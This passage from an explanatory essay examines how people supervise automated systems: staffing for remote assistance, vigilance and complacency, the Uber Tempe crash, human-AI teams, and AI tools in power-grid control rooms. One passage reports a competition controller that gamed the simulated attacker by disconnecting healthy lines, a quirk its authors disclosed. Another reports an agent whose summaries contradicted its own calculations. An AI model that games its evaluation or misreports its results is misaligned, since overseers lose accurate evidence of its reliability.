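If a machine stops working until it gets an answer, the backlog won't grow forever, because a stopped machine sends no new requests. The queue levels off when about 2,100 machines are running, since at four requests an hour each they send the 8,400 requests that the assistants can answer. The other 900 of the company's 3,000 machines are stopped, with 70 getting help and 830 waiting for it. The fan-out formula gives the same result. Each machine runs for 15 minutes and then needs half a minute of help, so one assistant can look after 31 machines and 70 assistants can look after 2,170, which is the 2,100 running plus the 70 getting help. Buying more machines would only make the queue longer.

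### When every machine needs help at once

These calculations assume that each machine gets into difficulty independently of the others. When that is true, larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare staff, because lulls in some machines' requests partly offset surges in others'. In the example with two requests an hour, requests occupy 50 assistants on average. The number needed at any moment typically varies by about the square root of 50, or 7, so a team of 70 is almost always enough. If the average were 5,000, the typical variation would be about 71, and a team of 5,200 would be enough just as often. The spare staff would fall from 40% of the average load to 4%.

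*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) estimates how many remote staff large American cities would need if all their traffic were driverless, and finds that the number grows more slowly than the amount of driving. For example, Los Angeles has about 2.1 times as much driving as Minneapolis but would need only about 1.8 times as many staff.

The advantage shrinks when requests arrive in groups. Daw and colleagues studied a system in which each difficult situation creates a batch of tasks for many assistants at once. Doubling the batch size doubles the staff needed. Planners who treat batches simply as a higher average number of requests will hire too few people.

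The error can be large. By their approximation, with an average load of 5,000 assistants, batches of 100 would raise the typical variation from about 71 to about 500. The company would then need roughly 1,400 spare assistants instead of 200 for the same total amount of work.

A storm or a power cut can make the whole fleet request help at once. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a surge of requests from Waymo's cars, though on a smaller scale. If all 3,000 machines in the hypothetical fleet request help at the same moment, 70 assistants need 21 minutes to answer them at 30 seconds each. If the unusual conditions raise the handling time to two minutes, the assistants need almost an hour and a half, even if their utilisation was comfortable the day before.

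*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning tasks such as handling test tubes would keep a shared operator busy for between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. The estimate is based on tests of one robot, and the paper notes that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Goodall considers a case in which software drives every car in the United States and needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours of driving, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California disengaged from automated driving in 2018. About 19,000 remote operators working in shifts could then support the whole country. But on average about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone. If an emergency lockdown made all of them need a remote driver, there would be nearly eight cars for every operator in the country, even if every operator were on duty.

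The 2018 rate is old, and better software would reduce routine requests. But it would solve the Boston problem only if the cars could also handle the emergency without help. A company that cuts its staff as routine requests become rarer will have fewer people to respond when a problem affects many cars at once.

### Paying for the peak or stopping the machines

A company could hire enough people to handle the worst moment. To answer 3,000 simultaneous requests within a minute, at 30 seconds each, it would need 1,500 assistants on duty instead of 70. If each cost $30 an hour, the extra 1,430, nearly all of them idle on an ordinary day, would cost about $376 million a year, or $125,000 per machine.

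The alternative is to let machines that can't continue safely wait in a *safe fallback state*, as when a car pulls over. With 70 assistants, the average machine would wait about 11 minutes, so the fleet would lose about 540 hours of work in one such event. At $50 an hour, that is $27,000. Even with one event a month, the company would lose only about $320,000 a year.

Lost work alone therefore can't justify staffing for the peak. With one event a month, the extra assistants would be worth their cost only if they prevented more than $31 million in other harm per event. The figures are invented, but the gap is so large that changing the wage or the value of the work would rarely reverse the result.

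How much harm a machine does by stopping depends on the machine and where it stops. A warehouse robot can often stand still for 11 minutes without hurting anyone. A car that stops in its lane can block an ambulance, and hundreds of stopped cars can do far more damage together than separately. In the road works that Colley and colleagues simulated, other drivers weren't allowed to overtake, so a car left waiting too long would cause a traffic jam. In the system that Xu and colleagues tested, drones without attention can return home or hold their position, though they can hold it only while their batteries last.

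Money is usually better spent on improving how machines stop than on a huge reserve of staff, though some spare assistants are still needed for ordinary rushes. Waiting is less dangerous when a car can leave the traffic lane by itself, and the car doesn't need a connection to do this. A storm that creates thousands of requests may also knock out the mobile network, and then the machines can't reach the assistants, however many there are.

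## Why people supervise reliable machines poorly

A company can calculate how many supervisors it needs, but the calculation assumes that they are paying attention and know what to do. Both become harder to guarantee as the machine improves. People pay less attention when little happens and check less when a system keeps getting things right. A supervisor who hasn't been in control needs time to work out what is going on, and the skills for taking over fade without use.

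### Attention fades when little happens

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943, according to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his test, which was as monotonous as the job, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report its rare double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Shorter watches, breaks and feedback improved performance, and amphetamines did so temporarily.

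Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argues from this kind of research that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. The 10% fall Mackworth found is less drastic, but a supervisor of dangerous equipment may get only one chance to notice a fault. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

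A fall in detections doesn't always mean that people see less. *Beyond detection rate* recommends signal detection theory, which separates a watcher's ability to tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) from their readiness to report one (response bias). The usual measure of sensitivity is:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a watcher at first catches 85% of targets and raises false alarms 5% of the time, then later catches 75% and raises false alarms 2.2% of the time. Sensitivity is about 2.7 in both cases. The watcher can still distinguish targets from non-targets equally well but now wants more evidence before raising the alarm. A break might do little for this watcher, while a reminder of the consequences of missing a fault might do more.

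### Checking declines as trust grows

*Automation complacency* occurs when a person who has seen an automated system work well doesn't check it enough. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed.

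The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures. Steady performance seems to have been enough to make people relax.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency arises partly because busy people turn their attention elsewhere when the automation seems to be working. Freeing supervisors from other duties may therefore help, but it isn't a complete cure, because Mackworth's volunteers had only one task and still got worse at it.

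If a supervisor reviews 100 outputs a day and one in 20,000 is wrong, errors occur on average once every 200 working days. Skipping a check therefore saves effort and almost never has visible consequences.

Results from actual driving are more mixed. Cars with partial automation steer and adjust their speed, but the driver has to keep watching. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, but the pattern wasn't consistent. How much drivers relax probably depends on the system, the road and what else there is to do.

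### Taking over takes time

An operator who has been running a plant remembers the latest readings and has also worked out where the process is heading and what they will probably need to do next. A supervisor who takes over suddenly has to act without most of this knowledge. Bainbridge illustrates the problem with operators of manually controlled plants, who sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

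Automation can also hide a problem until it is well advanced. If a tank is leaking, a controller may keep the level steady by pumping in more liquid. The display looks normal until the pump reaches its limit, and then the operator has to deal with a large leak without warning.

Researchers have measured *takeover time* most often in cars, as the interval between a warning and the driver's first action to regain control. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 45 miles an hour travels about 54 metres. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away. Drivers may also put a hand on the wheel before they understand the situation.

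Bainbridge concludes that the speed of a failure should determine whether operators or an automatic system responds. Operators can shut down a process by hand if it can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process.

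### Skills fade without practice

An experienced operator can move a plant from one output level to another with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots, overcorrects and sends the output swinging around the target. Bainbridge warns that years of watching an automated process may turn the expert back into a novice. When the operator takes over, they may not know whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged adjustment.

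Operators' knowledge also becomes harder to recall when they seldom use it. They learn how a process behaves mainly by trying to control it, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They need these skills most when something has already gone wrong, so the person taking over should ideally be more skilled and less busy than average.

In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that the automation was relying on skills that later generations of operators wouldn't have. Most of the operators with manual experience have probably retired by now. Bainbridge didn't estimate how quickly skills decline, and the rate surely differs between tasks such as steering an aircraft and diagnosing a pump. Simulator practice can slow the decline, at least for foreseeable faults.

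### The ironies of automation

The central argument of *Ironies of Automation* is that these problems reinforce one another. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designer didn't know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. They then have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, but they can only do this well if they have been controlling the process themselves.

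Companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person can, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The person can't follow every calculation in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Someone whose judgment wasn't good enough to make the decision may not be able to judge the result well either.

As the machine improves, people step in less often and get less practice. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training, which is the last of Bainbridge's ironies.

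A more reliable machine can make the system safer even if people supervise it less well. Suppose a machine fails 100 times a year and its supervisors miss 10% of the failures, which causes ten accidents. If an improved machine fails ten times a year but its complacent supervisors miss 40% of the failures, there are four accidents, or 60% fewer. Accidents increase only if the share of failures that supervisors miss rises by a larger factor than the number of failures falls. However, even if there are fewer accidents, those that remain could be more serious.

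Researchers have tested this trade-off in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Their pooled results give a rank correlation, from −1 to +1, between the degree of automation and each outcome. More automation was associated with better routine performance (+0.51), a somewhat lower workload (−0.24), a poorer grasp of the situation (−0.29), and worse performance when the automation failed and people had to continue by hand (−0.34).

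The trade-off was sharpest when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that included this shift, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure seems to come from only two experiments. If that figure holds up, it favours tools that leave a real choice to the operator, such as a grid planning tool that offers several switching layouts. A tool that presents one answer for approval may leave the operator less prepared to work without it.

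Most of these experiments used students as participants, and rank correlations don't measure the size of the effects. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 experiments were reasonably chosen but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that laboratory experiments can't predict. The −0.34 figure is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting what will happen in a particular control room. The direction of the effect is more believable, because it also fits what happened in a well-documented fatal crash.

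### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. By then the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. This account draws mainly on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

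| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
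| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

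Two braking systems might have helped, but neither did. Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its emergency braking on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles an hour before impact in the other three.

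Uber's software could brake too, but the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so it programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software wouldn't use it just to soften the impact. The operator was supposed to handle these cases, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

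The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in clear view, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. Because 1.9 seconds is less than the average takeover time in the driving studies, a driver who needed a warning to look up might still have hit her, although at a lower speed.

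Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet that made note-taking simpler and removed the second person, which it said let it run more test cars. The change increased the number of cars per supervisor, but it also removed someone who might have seen Herzberg, or at least discouraged the driver from watching television. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people.

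Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

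The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there and the state's weak supervision. It ruled out fatigue and lack of experience, so the crash provides little evidence about fading skills.

The word "complacency" is debatable here. The operator deliberately broke the rules by streaming a show, and the NTSB calls the long glance a clear case of deliberate distraction. But the NTSB also treats such distraction as a typical effect of automation that rarely fails. After dozens of uneventful laps, watching the show probably felt safe. Given 18 earlier cases, Uber had good reason to expect that someone would make that choice.

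When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in the car again and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the crash, newer software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. Most of these changes made the car less dependent on one person's attention.

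### Whether adding a person improves results

According to Gaube and colleagues, human oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. A person can take over when the AI reaches its limits, or catch and correct its errors. The third way is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone, which requires the person to overrule the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right.

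*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments to test whether people working with AI outperform the better of the two working alone. On average, they did worse, though they did better than people alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

Whether combining people and AI improved accuracy depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, as people too often overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when the AI is wrong. As AI improves, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews, where the AI was more accurate alone than with a person.

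Gaube and colleagues also warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases. This can happen in physical settings too. For example, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus.

But these experiments usually score average accuracy, which counts every mistake the same, while in physical control some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose an AI issues 10,000 commands to a plant, and ten are dangerous. A reviewer catches five of these but wrongly blocks 100 good commands. The share of correct decisions falls from 99.9% to just under 99%, so the reviewer has made things worse by the usual measure. But if a wrongly blocked command costs $1,000 and a dangerous one costs $1 million, the reviewer has cost the company $100,000 and saved it $5 million. In this example, the reviewer is worth having whenever a dangerous command costs more than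 20 times as much as a wrongly blocked one, before counting wages.

Other differences make supervisors look better in the experiments than they would at work. An AI that is wrong a quarter of the time keeps people alert, and they can take their time assessing a hotel review. A supervisor of reliable equipment might wait months for an error and then have two seconds to respond.

There is much less evidence about how people supervise current AI in control rooms. The GridOptions test at TenneT contained no bad suggestions for operators to catch. Gaube and colleagues think research on aviation and nuclear power still applies, but that drift and AI agents that act over many steps add new difficulties. They also think researchers don't yet understand when oversight works.

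### The accidents that people prevent

Accident records leave out the errors that supervisors catch, which makes supervisors look worse than they are. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors in a year, and its supervisors catch 95. The records contain only the other five, and a supervisor failed in every one. Removing the supervisors could raise the number of accidents from five to 100, but an analyst who reads only the records might conclude that supervisors are useless.

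The Tempe investigation suggests what such a file leaves out. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks while the software was driving. The software made no allowance for such people, so operators probably braked for them sometimes. At other times the pedestrian probably waited, or the software avoided a collision anyway. None of these encounters led to an accident report.

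Companies can record some of the times a supervisor intervenes. When an operator took over from Uber's software, two buttons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds, and the operator was supposed to press "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous. But since nobody saw what the car would have done alone, counting every takeover as an accident prevented would exaggerate the value of supervisors.

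## Power grids: what machines decide and what waits for an operator

On a power grid, the time available for a decision largely determines whether a person makes it. A short circuit requires a response within a fraction of a second, so engineers automated decisions like that decades ago. Planners have all evening to prepare the next day's switching. The open question is about slower decisions, such as how to relieve an overloaded line, which operators still make themselves even though software can now propose an answer in seconds.

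### From milliseconds to days

| Time available | Typical decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnect a line that has a short circuit | A protective relay |
| Seconds to a few minutes | Adjust generation to keep the frequency steady | Automatic controllers |
| Minutes to hours | Reroute power, or pay power stations to change their output | Operators in the control room |
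| Hours to days | Check tomorrow's grid and prepare switching plans | Planners and operators |

A short circuit can send many times the normal current through a line and damage equipment almost at once. A protective relay, which measures the current and voltage at its end of the line, usually gets the line disconnected in about a tenth of a second, before a person could read an alarm. Engineers choose and test the relay's settings in advance, so people still decide how it will respond, but they can't change that decision during the fault.

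Frequency control is slower but also automatic. European grids run at 50 hertz. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Controllers at power stations and batteries respond within seconds, and a central controller then keeps adjusting the output of selected plants. If the frequency still falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers without an operator's approval, in an order that engineers set beforehand.

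In Switzerland, an AI tool recently took over the activation of control energy from operators. It forecasts the gap between generation and consumption, then picks and activates the cheapest offers. According to Swissgrid (2026), operators had all the data they needed for this but often lacked the time to analyse it on busy days. The task also suits automation because it recurs constantly and a poor choice usually only costs some money until the next one corrects it.

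Rearranging the grid is harder to hand over to a machine, because each case is different and a bad layout may look fine until something else breaks.

### Surviving the loss of any one element

Grid operators have to run the grid so that it can lose any one line, transformer or generator without overloading the rest. Engineers call this the N−1 rule, where N is the number of elements in service.

Suppose two identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If they carry 60 each, neither is overloaded. But if one fails, all 120 megawatts shift to the other, which overheats and may fail too. To satisfy the rule, the operator has to limit the pair to 100 megawatts, half their combined capacity. With three lines, the limit would be 200 out of 300.

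Checking the rule takes a lot of computing. A standard test grid has 186 lines and 62 generators, so a full check simulates 248 single losses. Repeating this for every hour of a day takes nearly 6,000 calculations for one layout of the switches. Each hour also has more than 30,000 possible pairs of losses, which is one reason operators usually check only selected pairs.

The time a person needs to respond also affects how much power the grid can carry, even on days when nothing breaks. A line takes a while to heat up, so it can often exceed its normal limit briefly. Suppose each of the city's two lines can carry 130 megawatts for 15 minutes. The pair can then carry 130 megawatts if the operator can reliably relieve an overload within that time, but otherwise the limit stays at 100. A tool that finds remedies faster could raise the limit, but only if the person who approves them always answers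 in time.

### One congestion decision, step by step

GridOptions is a decision-support tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT. Its first version covered part of a 110-kilovolt network with nine controllable substations, in an area where cheap land had attracted many solar parks.

The process starts in the evening with a forecast of the next day's generation and demand. Viebahn and colleagues describe this data as usually flawed, because forecasts are uncertain. The tool and the operator work from the same forecast, so an error in it can mislead both.

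Software then calculates the load on every line, first with everything in service and then after each single loss. Operators prefer the simplest layout, which keeps the couplers that join each substation's busbars closed all day. If a single loss would overload a line in this layout, they need an alternative.

To find alternatives, the developers calculate the flows for every permitted layout with a simplified method. They discard any layout in which one failure would cut off part of the grid, and favour those that work for many hours in a row. The program then searches for the best sequence of layouts for the day, much as a navigation app searches for a route. Each switching action and each heavily loaded line adds a penalty, and the program finds the sequence with the lowest total penalty. Changing the weight of each penalty produces different strategies, and a final selection leaves 20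 to 30 that differ in which substations they use.

TenneT runs this search in the background to update its fixed shortlist. For each new day, the tool recalculates the shortlisted strategies with a full power-flow model. This should catch errors in the simplified method's line loadings. It may miss strategies that cause voltage problems or instability, since the tool's first version didn't include these among its objectives.

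The operator now checks the results. In their later study of the tool's users, Viebahn and colleagues recorded three operators and broke the work into 20 steps. Operators look for the overloaded hours, identify the affected lines, and compare the alternatives in the same way. Finally, they open a drawing of the substation to see which switches would move. Some skipped the drawing because they already knew the switching, which makes sense for a familiar strategy but removes a chance to notice an unusual switch position.

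Operators carry out the plan by giving switching instructions over the telephone, and may have to coordinate with people in substations or at other companies. The tool marks equipment that nobody can switch remotely. By the time operators give the instructions, they have fresh measurements from the grid and one more chance to notice if the forecast was wrong.

This last check happens under more pressure than the one the evening before. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis based partly on observing TenneT's control room, reports that when conditions differ from the forecast, operators have to search several separate systems for a remedy and, with little time, accept worse options.

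Both computation and human review can be slow, so removing the approval step would not be enough to make these processes fast. TenneT considered an hour of computing acceptable in the evening process, but running the full search every day could have kept operators waiting too long. LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, reports that TenneT's calculations for a European security check during the day took longer than the required interval. NESO, the British system operator, found that switching-optimisation software was too slow for use within the day, especially with full power-flow calculations, and that the software's interfaces were poorly suited to control rooms.

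### What control rooms use now

Most AI tools that grid operators have put into service, including GridOptions, only inform or advise. In calculations, GridOptions' simple strategies can often cut line loading by 10–20%, but this figure does not show how often operators chose them or how much money they saved.

ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, with some 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible consumers, and the other detects unusual market prices. Neither tool switches equipment, though a bad forecast could lead an operator to a bad decision. ERCOT sees promise in language models as supporting tools, but considers their randomness and limited working memory a problem for critical uses.

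In April 2026 the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion, an assistant that helps control-room staff with analysis. The German electrical engineering association VDE (2026) reports that the assistant doesn't intervene in the grid and that many grid companies are short of experienced staff. A tool like this can reduce the time operators spend gathering information without reducing the number of decisions they have to make.

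Swissgrid's automatic tool is the exception, but it only buys balancing energy and doesn't change how the grid is connected.

### What software achieves on simulated grids

Software acts much faster and more independently in simulation. The main testing ground is *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions that grew out of research at RTE, the French grid company. Competitors submit a program that has to keep a simulated grid running while demand changes, lines fail and equipment goes offline for maintenance.

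*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for the 2026 competition's 186-line test grid. At each five-minute step, the controller can list possible actions, simulate the next ten minutes for each, and choose the one with the best predicted result. It can change switches, generation, renewable output and storage together.

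The controller completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. In local tests it completed 706 of 764, compared with only 152 when no action was taken. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds. Speed is therefore not an obstacle, but reliability still is, because 19 failures in 208 weeks amount to nearly five a year. The simulated grid suffers far more attacks on its lines than a normal one, so this rate doesn't predict how often the controller would fail on a real grid. Even so, a grid company would need much stronger evidence before letting it run alone.

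Part of the result also depends on a quirk of the competition's simulated opponent, which disconnects important lines. If one of the lines it could attack in a region is already out of service, it cancels the attack. The controller therefore disconnects one such line in each region. Without this trick, attacks rose from 62 to 2,378, and the controller completed 679 of the local scenarios instead of 706.

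Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this and warn that a different attacker could exploit the missing lines. On a real grid, having a line already open wouldn't prevent storm damage, and it would leave the grid with less spare capacity. An experienced operator would probably question a command to disconnect a healthy line for no visible reason. An overall score wouldn't reveal the problem, which is a good reason for people to inspect a controller's individual decisions during testing, even if they can't approve each one later.

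An earlier competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), tried to account for the operator's limited attention by giving each program an "attention budget". Each alarm to the operator used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three. A program therefore had to save its alarms for situations it didn't expect to handle.

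If the simulated grid failed, the program's alarm score depended on how many minutes earlier, *t*, it had raised the alarm:

score = 100 × (1 − |35 − *t*| / 25)

Warnings scored highest 35 minutes before the failure, which the designers thought would give an operator time to study the problem. A warning 20 minutes ahead earned 40 points, and one in the last 10 minutes earned nothing because it was too late to be useful. Warnings more than an hour ahead didn't count either. Naming the wrong part of the grid reduced the score by a third, and failing without a valid alarm carried a 200-point penalty.

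This is a sensible way to make software alert an operator early and sparingly. But the competition represents the operator only as a number, so it doesn't show that a real person, called in after hours without incident, could understand the problem and fix it in 35 minutes.

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is trying to bring this work closer to control rooms. It covers electricity, railways and air traffic, and studies three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. By September 2025 it had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's research website. In February, AI4REALNET (2026) described its code as still in testing, with integration at RTE planned for April. LF Energy's *AINETUS* presents the open-source successor, which advises operators on switching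 and redispatch and is at the foundation's "sandbox" stage. These tools have not yet produced results from a working control room.

### Language models as grid analysts

Grid companies are introducing language models through planning studies, where there is time to find mistakes before anyone switches equipment on the grid. For example, an engineer may ask whether the grid can supply a new data centre. An *agent*, a language model that can use other software, then sets up and runs the simulations and summarises the results.

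Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, tested such an agent on six tasks of increasing difficulty, measured by the number of operations that must be done in sequence. They tried each task ten times with models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, on grids of four sizes.

On the two smaller grids, the agent could find where to connect a 100-megawatt load and check whether a new generator could support the voltage. It succeeded every time with OpenAI's model, but with DeepSeek's it left out part of the load in half of its attempts at the first task. The model detected the omission and tried again, but the surrounding software had a flaw and returned the old results.

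The agent failed all four harder tasks, the first of which applied the single-loss rule around a new load. With OpenAI's model, it used up to 100,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes, without sending any failure cases to the simulator. It also failed on the two largest grids, mainly because of inefficient code. A later version can handle the two easiest tasks on a grid of 10,000 connection points.

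RTE's researchers had more success with the single-loss rule. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) gave an agent tools built around complete tasks, including single-loss analysis. In preliminary tests, the agent carried out this analysis in several steps, even on grids as large as RTE's own. The paper doesn't give a success rate, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the Oak Ridge agent failed at least partly because of its tools. Improvements in models since the Oak Ridge study may also explain some of the difference.

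For a supervisor, the most worrying result in the first study is that the agent's extra recommendations didn't consistently match the simulator's numbers, even when the simulation was correct. Someone who reads only the summary could approve a conclusion that the calculation contradicts. In RTE's design, an expert approves the agent's plan before work starts and reviews results as the study goes on. The agent can also export its calculations as a program that another engineer can rerun. This takes longer than reading a summary, but it gives the reviewer something independent to check.

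### Whether the operator should have the final say

In a November 2024 white paper, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grids, said the operator should have the final input when AI assists with real-time operations. The paper reflects the industry's caution, though it isn't a binding standard. PJM's refusal in 2026 to consider autonomous operation suggests that the industry is still cautious.

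Operator approval makes most sense for unusual decisions that can wait. An operator may know about things that don't appear in the data, such as repair crews, a neighbouring company's plans or a faulty sensor.

The main objection is that operators are running out of time. Marot and colleagues argued in 2020 that operators would have to consider 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Familiar remedies may also stop working as wind and solar change how power flows through the grid, and an operator can take months to learn a new part of it. RTE also wanted to make at least twice as much use of rerouting power and adjusting output, which means more decisions for the same people.

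Operators work with a new snapshot of the grid every five minutes, according to TU Delft. If a program proposed an action for every snapshot, operators would have 288 proposals to review each day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 48 hours, enough to occupy two people around the clock. Each approval would also arrive after a newer snapshot had replaced the one it was based on.

Marot and colleagues propose an assistant that ranks the operator's tasks on a single screen and shows only the information relevant to each, while the operator stays responsible. They argue that an operator can't watch everything. A person could still have the final say on a small number of important decisions.

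This compromise works only while the number of important decisions stays small. If the grid needs corrections every few minutes, a person can't properly assess each one, and approval would become a habit of clicking "accept". Operators could then let software act within set limits, as they already do for frequency control, and approve anything outside those limits individually. The hard part is gathering enough evidence that the software is safe within the limits, which simulated competitions don't yet provide.

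### The 2003 blackout: operators without alarms

Two blackouts best illustrate the limits of human operators, and AI caused neither. The first began in Ohio on 14 August 2003, on the network of the company FirstEnergy, and cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. This account follows the findings of the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated the blackout.

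| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The grid can still survive any single loss | The alarm software stops working, and nobody notices |
| 15:05 | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
| 15:32 | A second major line does the same | No alarm |
| 15:41 | A third major line does the same | Operators begin to realise that their computers aren't updating |
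| 16:06 | A relay disconnects a fourth major line, and failures start to spread rapidly | Too late to stop the cascade |
| 16:13 | The cascade is over | |

After the first line failed, the grid could no longer survive every possible next failure. Operators were supposed to restore that ability within 30 minutes, but they didn't know it was gone. They relied on alarms to notice changes, and when none sounded, they assumed all was well.

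Neighbouring companies, customers and the regional coordinator telephoned FirstEnergy about problems, starting at 14:32, but its operators saw no alarms on their screens and discounted the calls. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that a server had crashed and restarted it, but they didn't check with the operators that the alarms worked again. The regional coordinator's analysis tool was also out of action for most of the afternoon, partly because someone had fixed a problem and forgotten to turn its automatic mode back on.

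The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have averted the blackout. But nobody takes such a drastic step without knowing that the grid is in danger. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power but lacked epistemic access.

The fourth line was overloaded but had no short circuit. A relay disconnected it because its high current and low voltage matched the relay's settings for a fault. Other relays then disconnected more lines and generators in the same way. Each device followed its own rule, and together they spread the blackout faster than anyone could respond.

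The alarm failure matters for AI tools that call an operator only when they need help. Such a tool saves operators' attention because its silence normally means that nothing is wrong, but the screen looks the same if the tool has stopped working. A regular test signal would be an easy way to detect a complete breakdown. It wouldn't show that a running program had misjudged the situation, so operators would still need another source of information and a reason to believe it.

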